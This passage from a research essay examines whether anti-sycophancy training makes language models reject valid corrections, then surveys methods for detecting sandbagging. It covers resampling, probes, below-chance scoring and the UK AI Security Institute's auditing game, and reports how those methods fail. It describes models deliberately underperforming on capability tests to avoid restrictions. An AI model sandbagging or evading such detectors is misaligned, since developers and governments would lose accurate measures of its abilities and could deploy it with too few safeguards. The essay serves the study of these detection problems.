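| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% |

Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers than either Gemini model, and also more wrong ones. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%.

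Guessing is also different from resisting correction. The benchmark records an answer before anyone has objected to it, and a model that guesses freely may readily give up its guesses when challenged. Guessing doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated either. If a model assigns 30% confidence to each of ten answers and gets three right, its confidence is accurate, but the other seven still count as hallucinations. The model is only answering at low confidence, whereas under this scoring rule a guess raises the expected score when it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

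The relation could even be the reverse. An answer given with 30% confidence should be easy to correct, because almost any informed objection outweighs it. A model that answers only when it is very sure will make fewer errors, but it will be confident in the ones it makes, so by Bayes' rule it should reject a larger share of the valid corrections it receives. To test this, an experimenter would have to object to right and wrong answers given with the same confidence, and compare how often each model changes them.

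## Does training models not to yield to users make them reject good corrections?

A model may keep a wrong answer because it was trained not to yield to users, but tests on a finished model can't establish this. The direct test is to compare how a model responds to good corrections before and after that training.

### How a model could learn to ignore corrections

A developer who wants a model to stop giving up right answers might collect questions the model answers correctly, add a user who disagrees, and train the model to prefer replies that keep the answer. For example, the model says that "seventeen" has four e's, the user says "I think it's five, are you sure?", and the preferred reply is still "four".

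Two rules would produce every preferred reply in this data. The model could keep its answer unless the user gives a good reason to change it, or keep it whatever the user says. Because the model's first answer is right in every example, training never penalises the second rule.

A common training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. The gain of a reply is the logarithm of its probability in the trained model divided by its probability in the original model. For each pair, DPO tries to minimise:

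loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred reply − gain of rejected reply))

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and β is a constant that limits how far the model drifts from the original. The loss falls when "four" becomes more likely after the objection and "five" less likely, regardless of why the model keeps its answer.

The developer could add examples in which the model starts out wrong and the user is right. The model could then no longer succeed by always keeping its first answer, but it could still learn other shortcuts. If all the bad objections say "Are you sure?" and all the good ones begin "Here is a reference note", the model can learn to react to the opening words.

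### What to compare before and after training

A falling cave rate is not enough to show progress, because a model that never changes an answer has a cave rate of zero and a repair rate of zero. Evaluations therefore have to report both rates together.

| Cave rate after training | Repair rate after training | Likely effect of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same or rises | The model is better at telling good objections from bad ones |
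| Falls | Falls | The model changes its answers less, whether or not the objection is good |
| Rises | Rises | The model changes its answers more readily |
| Rises | Falls | The model is worse at telling good objections from bad ones |

The comparison should use questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training. Suppose a model starts with 100 wrong answers. Half are to easy questions, where it accepts 90% of corrections, and half are to hard ones, where it accepts 30%, so its repair rate is 60%. Training then teaches it the answers to 40 of the easy questions:

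repair rate after training = (10 × 90% + 50 × 30%) / 60 = 40%

The rate has fallen by 20 points even though the model responds to each correction exactly as it did before.

The experimenter also needs to measure accuracy without any objection, in case the training made the model worse in general. Shapira and colleagues tried two system prompts, or standing instructions, against sycophancy. One cut the share of answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave up under a user's influence from 57% to 22%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU from 57% to 36% when no user was trying to influence it. The experimenter should also measure confidence before and after training, since a model that has become surer of its answers will refuse more corrections without having learned to resist users.

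### The over-correction test

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tested whether models trained against sycophancy still accept good suggestions. They took 1,000 questions that models had first answered incorrectly and added the hint "I think the answer is [correct answer], I am not sure."

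After fine-tuning on artificial examples that reward disagreement with a user's false claims, three older models accepted fewer than half of the correct suggestions: Mistral 7B accepted 27.4%, LLaMA2 7B 35.2%, and Qwen2.5-7B 46.7%.

Their own method, SMART, trains the model's reasoning instead. It searches through many possible chains of reasoning, trying more branches where the model is unsure how to continue. It then rewards each step for reducing uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy:

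reward for a step = entropy before the step − entropy after it

If two answers are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. A step that changes their probabilities to 90% and 10% reduces the entropy to 0.47 bits, so the model earns a reward of 0.53. It earns a further reward if its final answer is correct.

The table compares the methods on two of the models. Without any suggestion from a user, Mistral correctly answered 48.4% of the questions in the misleading-user test, and Qwen2.5 correctly answered 56.7%.

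| Method | Mistral: right despite a misleading user | Mistral: correct suggestions accepted | Qwen2.5: right despite a misleading user | Qwen2.5: correct suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step, no training | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning to disagree | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
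| SMART | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

SMART did better than fine-tuning on both measures, so a model can become harder to mislead and still accept most correct suggestions. With SMART, LLaMA2 accepted 72.1% of them, slightly less than the 75.2% it accepted with the step-by-step prompt.

The comparison has no figures for the original models without special prompting, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning lowered acceptance. The step-by-step prompt is the closest substitute because it leaves the weights unchanged. If that substitute is fair, fine-tuning lowered acceptance by 27 to 40 points.

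But much of that lost acceptance probably never came from the model recognizing that a correction was right. With the step-by-step prompt, Mistral was right only 9.3% of the time when a user misled it, which suggests that it accepted most suggestions, right or wrong. Beigi and colleagues did not check this by offering wrong suggestions on the 1,000 questions.

Training with a reward like SMART's could also make a model overconfident, because entropy falls just as much when the model becomes sure of a wrong answer, and only the reward for the final answer discourages this. Checking the model's calibration before and after training would reveal any such effect.

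### Training against pressure, for updating, or for both

Ma and colleagues did measure the same models before and after training. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-8B, with four sets of questions:

- TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions
- PopQA, on facts about people, places and works
- EX-FEVER, which asks whether a claim is true or false
- AQuA, multiple-choice algebra problems

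When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note supporting the correct one. The cave rate therefore measures how the model responds to pressure, and the repair rate measures how it responds to evidence. In another version, the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

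Before training, the two Llama models and Gemma gave up between half and three-quarters of their right answers on average. Qwen3 gave up only 17%, yet it repaired 54% of its wrong answers, close to the others' 60% to 64%. A model can evidently resist pressure without ignoring evidence. Presenting the note as the user's opinion lowered every model's average repair rate by 7 to 15 points.

They then used DPO to train three versions of each model. One learned from examples of keeping right answers under pressure, one from examples of correcting wrong answers when given evidence, and one from both.

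Llama 3.1 on EX-FEVER is the clearest case of a trade-off. A typical claim is that the Tesla Model S is an electric car from a company based in Austin, Texas, and the note identifies the maker and where it is based. Before training, Llama 3.1 gave up 91% of its right answers under pressure and repaired 80% of its wrong ones after reading the note. The table shows how each kind of training changed its results, in percentage points.

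| Training | Cave rate | Repair rate, reference note | Repair rate, note as user's opinion | Accuracy with no follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 | −7.1 |
| For updating | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 | 0.0 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 | +2.6 |

Training against pressure removed about a third of the caving but two-thirds of the repairs. When the note appeared as the user's opinion, the repair rate fell from 56% to roughly 8%. (These comparisons are approximate because the starting rates come from a different half of the questions.)

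Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the lost repairs, since the same model used notes of this kind successfully before training. Its accuracy without a follow-up fell by 7.1 points, so the training did some general damage, but too little to explain the 53.7-point drop. This is among the best evidence that training can produce stubbornness. It would be stronger if Ma and colleagues had also measured the model's confidence, or had asked the trained model in a new conversation whether the notes were right.

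Training on both kinds of example kept most of the reduction in caving and restored the repairs. In this case, one-sided training data caused the avoidable loss of repairs.

**How general is the trade-off?** Training against pressure lowered the cave rate in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Ma and colleagues count a trade-off in nine of those 12, but they include any fall in either repair rate, however small. For Llama 3.1 on TruthfulQA, one repair rate rose by 0.1 points and the other fell by 3.0, about two questions in a test of 120.

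Across the 12 combinations, the median change in the repair rate with a reference note was a drop of only 3 points. The large drops, of 18 to 54 points, were all in the two Llama models on EX-FEVER and AQuA. On PopQA, training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure lowered its cave rate by 41.9 points and raised its repair rate by 9.6. Llama 3.2 on TruthfulQA and Gemma on AQuA showed no trade-off either.

PopQA may be easier because the notes often contain the missing name, which a model can copy. On EX-FEVER, the model has to work out whether the note supports the claim.

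Adding examples of good updating did not always help. After Llama 3.2 was trained on examples of both holding firm and updating, its repair rate still fell by 24.3 points on EX-FEVER and 17.7 on AQuA. Training only for updating often made models cave more. On AQuA, it raised Llama 3.1's repair rate by 15.0 points but also raised its cave rate by 11.7.

Unlike the other models, Qwen3 caved more often after training against pressure, with its cave rate rising by 4.5 to 17.4 points across all four question sets. It had caved little before training, which left less room for improvement but doesn't explain why it got worse. Simpler fine-tuning on only the preferred replies lowered its cave rate slightly on three of the four sets.

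These experiments leave out two tests that matter for rejected corrections. The notes always supported the correct answer, so a model that believed every note would have had a perfect repair rate. Also, no user corrected a wrong answer by stating the right one without evidence, as Husk did with "it's four". Training against pressure might make a model even more likely to reject corrections of that kind, because they look most like the messages it learned to resist.

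### Do caving and correcting use the same parts of the model?

A trade-off would be hard to avoid if the same parts of a model made it yield to pressure and accept good corrections. To look for such parts, Ma and colleagues estimated how much each neuron, a single unit in the network, moved the model towards or away from the right answer when a follow-up message arrived. They then compared the most influential neurons for messages that applied pressure with those for messages that offered evidence.

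Among the top 50 neurons on each list, 38% to 90% appeared on both, depending on the model and question set. Among the top 5,000, the overlap was 26% to 80%, compared with 1% to 2% expected by chance. The average activation changes from the two kinds of message also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

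This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because both lists come from comparing a conversation that has a follow-up message to one that doesn't. Some neurons may respond to any second message, including a request to answer again. A neutral follow-up would be a better baseline.

The overlap also predicts the trade-off only in some models. In both Llama models, 64% to 71% of the top 5,000 neurons overlapped on EX-FEVER and AQuA, where the models lost many repairs after training against pressure. The overlap was 38% to 44% on the other two datasets, where they lost none. But Gemma lost few or no repairs on EX-FEVER and AQuA, even though its overlap there was 78% to 80%.

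Shapira and colleagues provide stronger evidence by removing parts of the model and measuring what changes. They looked for weights in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B that supported yielding to a user without good reason. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss, which means making the sycophantic reply less likely:

predicted rise in loss = −w × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

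They excluded weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights, out of billions, to zero. None of the examples they used to choose the weights contained a correct suggestion or a claim from an expert or reference work.

On new questions, pruning reduced the share of answers that Llama abandoned under a user's influence from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's share from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Performance barely changed on most other tasks, including one that required learning made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so the pruned models could still learn from the conversation in general.

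But correct suggestions also became less effective. The table shows how far a suggestion raised the log-odds of the answer it named.

| Suggestion | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, from the user | 5.9 | 3.0 | 19.1 | 13.3 |
| Correct, from a reliable source | 6.1 | 2.9 | 24.9 | 18.7 |
| Wrong, from the user | 5.6 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| Wrong, from a reliable source | 6.5 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

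A rise of 6.1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 460, while a rise of 2.9 multiplies them by about 17. In Llama, pruning cut the effect of correct suggestions by half or slightly more and that of wrong ones by 35% to 40%, so the model became less selective. In Qwen, it cut the effect of correct suggestions by 25% to 30% and that of wrong ones by 36% to 42%. The ratio between the two losses differed between the models, so the shared weights don't fix it.

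When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as in the original selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviors depend on only some of the same weights.

Training might therefore be able to separate them. Ma and colleagues tried to separate them by steering activations along only the part of each direction that the other does not share. With this change, 10 of 36 settings improved repairs without increasing caving, up from 5. They tested it only on TruthfulQA, where a single question can change a rate by one or two points.

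### Which stage of ordinary training changes the behavior?

Most models go through several stages of training, and few developers publish the versions in between. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three families of small models whose developers did publish them: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). Developers pre-train a base model on text, then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations, then preference training on pairs of better and worse replies. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

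At each stage, the models answered up to 500 school mathematics questions and 500 medical ones. Another model then wrote objections to each answer, arguing for a wrong answer if the original was right and for the right answer if it was wrong. The objections ranged from a plain contradiction to one with an invented citation.

Yang and colleagues mainly conclude that preference training is not the chief source of sycophancy, because most of it is present by the end of SFT. They base this on cave rates and on two tests of agreement and flattery. They also report repair rates, which show whether any training stage made the models more stubborn.

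| Model and stage | Mathematics: cave rate | Mathematics: repair rate | Medicine: cave rate | Medicine: repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, base | 65.6% | 83.7% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| SmolLM3, after SFT | 37.0% | 47.9% | 86.0% | 85.5% |
| SmolLM3, after preference training | 30.7% | 40.5% | 83.5% | 82.1% |
| SmolLM3, final | 25.2% | 48.9% | 80.2% | 85.9% |
| OLMo 3, base | 76.8% | 72.2% | 84.1% | 62.6% |
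| OLMo 3, after SFT | 46.9% | 38.1% | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| OLMo 3, after preference training | 53.5% | 40.4% | 82.2% | 77.0% |
| OLMo 3, final | 60.6% | 37.8% | 81.6% | 80.0% |
| Tülu 3, base | 54.6% | 66.9% | 61.2% | 61.0% |
| Tülu 3, after SFT | 27.6% | 43.3% | 79.6% | 84.7% |
| Tülu 3, after preference training | 23.0% | 73.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% |
| Tülu 3, final | 24.6% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 84.5% |

With the two subjects combined, all three model families caved less and repaired more at the end of training than at the start. The results for each subject are less encouraging. In mathematics, the rates of caving and repair both fell by 24 to 36 points between the base model and the end of SFT, which is consistent with the models becoming more stubborn. In medicine, both rates rose in every family, and after SFT the models changed about 80% to 87% of their answers whether the user was right or wrong.

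The fall in mathematics repairs may not be due to stubbornness. The fine-tuned models solved more of the problems, so the ones they still got wrong were probably harder. We estimate from the margins of error that the number of wrong answers fell by about half in SmolLM3 and by more in the other two models. OLMo 3 had only about 25 left after SFT. Comparing repair rates on the problems each model got wrong both before and after fine-tuning would show how much of the fall remains.

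Preference training had no consistent effect. In Tülu 3, it raised the repair rate in mathematics from 43.3% to 73.5%, whereas training that made the model stubborn would have lowered it. The cave rate fell slightly. In the other two families, preference training changed each rate by less than eight points.

SmolLM3 was also trained on reasoning examples before SFT. After that stage, it gave up only 8.2% of its right answers in mathematics and repaired 49.8% of its wrong ones. After SFT, it gave up 37.0% of its right answers and repaired no more of its wrong ones. This is the clearest sign that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model yield more without making it better at accepting valid corrections.

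These models are much smaller than the leading ones. In addition, larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so SFT may have introduced some effects of preference training.

### Are released models more stubborn because of their training?

The evidence about the leading models is less direct. In the comparison by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 followed users in 21% of cases and credible sources in 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed users in 78% and credible sources in 98%.

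These figures appear to be averages over two equal groups of questions. In one, the model was wrong and the suggestion was correct; in the other, the model was right and the suggestion was wrong. If so, a model that accepted only the correct suggestions would score 50%. Opus 5 scored 27%, so it rejected at least 46% of the credible sources' correct suggestions, even if it also rejected all the wrong ones. Sonnet 5 scored 98%, so it accepted at least 96% of the wrong suggestions and hardly distinguished good corrections from bad.

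The test may exaggerate how often Opus 5 would refuse in ordinary use. The models could reply only with an option letter, and short replies can make the trade-off look worse than it is. Some of Opus 5's answers that were marked wrong may also have been right, because the answer keys of such exams contain errors.

Even if the difference is real, it may not come from a trained habit. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that differences in initial confidence could produce the same pattern across models.

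To avoid this problem, they changed the behavior of individual models with system prompts against sycophancy and, in two open-weight models, with steering. The prompts mentioned only the user, but the models also became less willing to follow experts, textbooks and tools. The drop in following users correlated with the drop in following these sources at 0.87 in the closed models and 0.90 in the open ones.

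They argue that this comparison holds a model's initial confidence fixed, but one of the prompts lowered Llama's accuracy on ordinary questions and so may also have changed its confidence. A high correlation also shows only that the two drops tend to be large or small together. A prompt could greatly reduce deference to users while making the model reject only a few more useful corrections, and still fit the pattern.

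These tests show that trying to make a model defer less to users can also make it less responsive to good evidence. People outside Anthropic can't test whether the company's training did this to Opus 5, because they don't have a version of the model from before that training.

Outsiders could narrow the possibilities by sampling both models repeatedly and selecting questions on which each gives its usual answer equally often, say in 80% of fresh conversations. If Opus 5 still accepted fewer correct suggestions on those questions, higher initial confidence would be a less likely explanation than less trust in the source or a trained habit of keeping answers. Only Anthropic could tell whether training produced either of these, by comparing the cave and repair rates of versions it saved during training.

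## Can the same tests detect a model that underperforms on purpose?

Training a model not to yield to users can make it perform below its ability. A sandbagging model does so on purpose. Suppose a model counts the e's in "seventeen" correctly in everyday conversations, but answers three on a test where a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. A researcher who saw only the test, and then found signs that the model can count letters, might mistake it for an obstinate model.

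Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to decide what safeguards the models need. If a model underperforms on these tests on purpose, its developer may release it with too few safeguards.

### How sandbagging differs from obstinacy

A sandbagging model underperforms because of what a good answer would lead to. An obstinate model fails only when it has an earlier answer to keep and a user who objects, but a sandbagging model may fail on its first reply. It might even accept a correction readily, because repeating "four" after a user has supplied it reveals little about whether the model can count.

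To count as sandbagging, the shortfall also has to serve a goal, such as avoiding restrictions. A model isn't sandbagging if it does worse on exam-like questions only because it has learned to answer them briefly.

The second condition is much harder to test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) distinguishes a model's capability to do something from its propensity to do it unasked. The paper discusses a well-known experiment in which researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a right answer might reveal dangerous information. The model's accuracy fell, but this may show only that models follow instructions.

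Another experiment came closer to testing a model's propensity to underperform. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and warned it that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. It did worse with the warning than without it, and it mentioned the need to underperform in its written reasoning. The researchers didn't tell it to answer wrongly, although they supplied both the goal and the motive.

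Most detection experiments use models that researchers instructed or trained to underperform. This gives the researchers a known case to look for, but it can't show how often models underperform on purpose without such instruction or training.

### What each test would show

The entries below are predictions. "When it matters" means when the model has a reason to hide its ability.

| Test | Incapable model | Obstinate model | Sandbagging model |
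|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Right answer no more common than guessing would make it | Right answer can be common in fresh conversations | Right answer is rare when it matters and common otherwise |
| Probe for correctness | Cannot tell right from wrong answers | Ranks the right answer higher | Ranks the right answer higher |
| Counterfactual hints | Right and wrong suggestions work about equally well | Neither works well | Wrong suggestions may work better than right ones |
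| Changing who made the error | Misses the error whoever made it | Catches it in someone else's work | May miss it in anyone's work when it matters |
| Calibration | Errors become more common as questions get harder | Refuses corrections at every level of confidence | May fail easy questions that it answers confidently elsewhere |
| Training on correct examples | Improves slowly, if at all | Improves once the examples show it accepting valid corrections | May improve sharply after very few examples |

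**Resampling.** A sandbagging model could give a thousand wrong answers in a row if every new conversation looked like the same test, so the experimenter also has to vary the setting. *Playing Dumb* describes biosecurity questions each written in two versions, one worded like an exam and one like a casual query. When system prompts told leading models to sandbag, their accuracy differed by more than 50% between the versions.

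*Same Question, Different Lies* proposes a related method that compares a model's answers to several wordings of one question. The idea is that a model without the ability will fail in a consistent way, while a model that underperforms on purpose has to choose how to fail each time, so its failures will differ slightly. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a check of this kind caught 67% of cases of deliberate underperformance and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones.

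Those error rates would cause trouble if sandbagging were rare. Suppose they applied to 1,000 models, of which 10 sandbag:

sandbagging models flagged = 10 × 0.67 ≈ 7

honest models flagged = 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50

Only about one flagged model in eight would be sandbagging.

An honest model can also appear to underperform on purpose, because two wordings of a question are rarely equally hard and, on dangerous subjects, one may trigger more refusals. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), quotes OpenAI's warning that trained refusals can make scores understate a model's abilities. OpenAI counts such refusals as successes to get an upper limit on what the model can do.

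A probe for correctness can't distinguish obstinacy from sandbagging, because it may score the right answer higher in both cases. It can also score the right answer higher in a model that is doing neither but loses the information before it reaches the output.

Researchers have therefore trained other probes to detect deception itself. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* found that such probes caught 89% of sandbagging when the comparison mixed answers from several models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model. The probes had mostly learned to tell one model's activations from another's.

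Training a model to classify its own lies has a similar weakness. Researchers at Anthropic got open-weight models to lie in 12 settings, then trained the same models to judge whether they had lied. Their AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

A model that deliberately avoids right answers has a reason to reject correct hints and accept wrong ones. Neither ignorance nor a general habit of refusing to change answers would produce this pattern. But a false belief would if the wrong hint happened to fit it, and so would a mistake in the answer key. An experimenter who finds the pattern should check the key first, then see whether the pattern disappears when the same questions come up in ordinary conversation.

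**Attribution.** Many models catch an error in a user's message but not in their own reply. A sandbagging model could miss both during a test, as an incapable model would. Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" restored much of the missing performance. Such a sudden recovery is the innocent result that looks most suspicious here, but it doesn't suggest that the models had been hiding an ability.

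**Calibration.** Errors normally become more common as questions get harder and as the model's confidence falls. A model that fails on purpose may break this pattern. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to perform worse and compared it with a smaller model of about the same overall accuracy. They had graded the questions by how well six models, including the smaller model and Qwen3.5-4B before the training, did on them at two temperatures each.

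| Model | All questions | Easy third | Middle third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 73.4% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 15.2% |
| Larger model after the training | 75.3% | 78.2% | 79.7% | 41.4% |

(The overall figures include questions too easy or too hard to grade.)

The larger model missed more easy questions than the smaller one and solved many more hard ones. Its training had mostly added a preference for the letter D, even though these results look like deliberate failure. At this level of accuracy, the larger model chose D 46% of the time, while the smaller model chose no letter more than 28% of the time. When Gan and colleagues pushed accuracy down further, up to 97% of the new errors were answers of D. Faulty training could introduce such a bias by accident, so an uneven record on easy and hard questions isn't enough to show that a model is failing on purpose.

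Sorting the errors by type was less informative. Two people classified 740 replies by kind of mistake, such as a wrong method or a slip in calculation, and on reasoning questions the larger model's mix of errors matched the smaller model's. The categories may have been too coarse to show a difference. The paper reports that they did separate a deliberately sabotaged control from the smaller model, but it gives the size of that difference on reasoning questions as 0.21 in one place and 0.02 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

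Training on one worked example can't teach a model much chemistry, so a large gain afterward suggests that most of the skill was already there. But the example may only have taught the model to use the expected format or to keep working for longer. Training an obstinate model to accept valid corrections could bring a similar gain, so the gain shows that a model can do better but not why it did worse before.

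### Scores below chance

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when a patient may be faking memory loss. In a symptom validity test, they might show the patient some pictures, then pair each one with a new picture and ask which is familiar. A patient who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing, so one who gets far fewer right has probably recognised the pictures and avoided choosing them.

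For 20 such pairs, the chance that a guesser gets exactly k right is C(20, k) / 2²⁰. The chance of three or fewer is:

(1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140) / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0013

That is about one in 800. A normal score proves little, because even people who fake symptoms seldom score this low.

The test is weaker when each question has more options. With ten options, a guesser gets all 20 questions wrong 12% of the time, and equally strong evidence would require 64 wrong answers in a row.

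In *Below-Chance Blindness* (April 2026), Cacioli tried this test on three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 answers. One instruction described an evaluation and told the model to deliberately perform like a much weaker one.

None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance under that instruction. The lowest score was 15.6%, compared with 10% for guessing. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama followed it more, and its score in economics fell from 49.2% to 30.0%.

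A more specific instruction had a much larger effect. When Cacioli told the models to pick the option they thought least likely to be right, Qwen scored 2.4% in economics and 3.0% in physics, and Phi scored 3.0% in both economics and psychology. Each score comes from about 167 questions, and random guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a thousand tries. Both models could therefore identify many right answers well enough to avoid them, but a general request to do badly didn't make them avoid those answers. Llama never fell below 10%, even with the specific instruction.

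When told to underperform, Llama lowered its score in another way, by concentrating its answers on options E (31.8%) and F (26.1%). Its accuracy rose by 32.7 points on physics questions where E was right and fell by 22.7 points where A was right.

That study kept the options in a fixed order, so the wrong answers at E and F might just have been more tempting. A follow-up by Cacioli (2026), *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, rotated each question's options by a random number of places. The same three models answered the same 2,000 questions with and without the rotation, and with and without the instruction to underperform. Only Llama complied with that instruction enough for the main analysis.

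Llama chose E on 51.2% of questions in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation, even though every option had moved. The preference was therefore mostly for a place in the list or its letter, rather than for particular answers. (The design can't separate place from letter, because the letters stayed in order.)

The result for individual questions was less clear. Cacioli had decided in advance to count the preference as confirmed if Llama kept the same letter on more than half the questions, but it did so on only 37.3%. It chose the same content in its new position on 19.7%, and did neither on 43.0%. Content still affected when Llama chose E, since it did so on 72.1% of the questions where E was right, well above its overall rate of choosing E.

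When A was the right answer, the model's accuracy was 4.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing. But a model that rarely chooses A will often miss these questions even if it doesn't recognise the right answer. A test where A is often the right answer could therefore make a preference for other letters look like deliberate avoidance of the right answer.

Gan and colleagues show how to allow for this. If a model's choices are unrelated to the right answers, its expected score is the sum, over all the letters, of:

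share of questions where that letter is right × share of the model's answers with that letter

This sum can't be lower than the frequency of the least common correct letter. In their four-option test, that letter was D, which was correct on 23.7% of questions. A model that always answered D would therefore score 23.7%, slightly below the usual chance level of 25%, without any knowledge of the subject. Only a score clearly below 23.7% suggests that a model is using what it knows to avoid right answers.

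Larger models did score that low. Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer 250 questions at a set percentage of their ability.

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | not tested |

A model can score 1.2%, or three right answers out of 250, only if it can identify nearly all the right answers. Cacioli's negative result therefore doesn't extend to leading models. But these models were following an instruction, and Gan and colleagues call such a score "not a proof of intent". A model could also get this score if it misread the task as asking for wrong options, or if the letters in the answer key were shifted by one place.

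A score that is low but not below chance can also have an innocent cause. When Gan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer as a beginner student, its score fell from 96.8% to 32.0%. An evaluator who didn't know the system prompt contained such an instruction could mistake the role-play for ignorance or sandbagging.

### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could pick out sandbagging models. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team trained five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tasks unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, which let the red team confirm that the models still had the abilities. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, did not underperform.

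A second group, the blue team, had to identify the sandbagging models. It had a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, that it knew to be harmless. The tasks included reasoning puzzles, programming, hard science questions, tic-tac-toe and a hacking exercise.

In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Its judgment of a model counted as correct if it assigned a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to a sandbagging model, or at most 50% to a harmless one.

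| Model | Sandbagging? | Blue team's probability, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average. In the first phase, the team recommended deploying only Cedar. In the second, it gave Oak and Maple the same probability, so it got Maple right without being able to tell the two apart. The scoring rule encouraged extreme figures, so the 90s in the table may overstate the team's confidence.

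Five models are too few to estimate how often such audits fail, but one of the mistakes shows how they can. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team knew Llama was harmless, yet found Yew suspicious, partly because it repeated commands that had already failed. Small models often do this, as the experiments with failed tool calls showed. The team had expected Yew to be more capable than Llama and took its ordinary failures as signs of concealment. Someone who overestimates a model's abilities could misread a rejected correction in the same way.

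Changing the prompt also misled the blue team. A better prompt raised Oak's score on the hacking exercise by 8 points, but harmless models gained as much from other prompts, including some unrelated to the task. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did.

The blue team trained probes to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from its activations when it played a dishonest one. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tasks. After the game, the researchers confirmed that the scores fell when the trigger unlocked Cedar's full ability, and that the difference remained when they controlled for whether the answers were right. The probes were therefore detecting something related to the underperformance.

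The probes did much worse on the other models. Baobab and Oak often used double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, which set off the probes even though it had nothing to do with sandbagging. Oak's probe scores were no higher when it was underperforming than when it wasn't. Maple looked suspicious only because the blue team had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, and a larger set removed the effect. Even Cedar's results were odd in tic-tac-toe, where the probes tended to give higher deception scores when it played well.

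The blue team could not tell which probe results to trust and largely disregarded them. Running the same model with and without the suspected cause would have helped as a control, but outside an experiment nobody has a trigger that switches sandbagging off.

**Training on one example.** In the second phase, the blue team took one transcript of a Claude model solving a task, trained a model on it repeatedly, and measured the gain on the rest of the task. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tasks, so the team changed its mind about Cedar. Those scores were higher than the ones Cedar reached with its trigger, which the blue team did not have. The team ran out of time to train Yew at all, or to train Oak on the hacking exercise. When the researchers trained Oak on that exercise after the game, its score rose by about 35 points.

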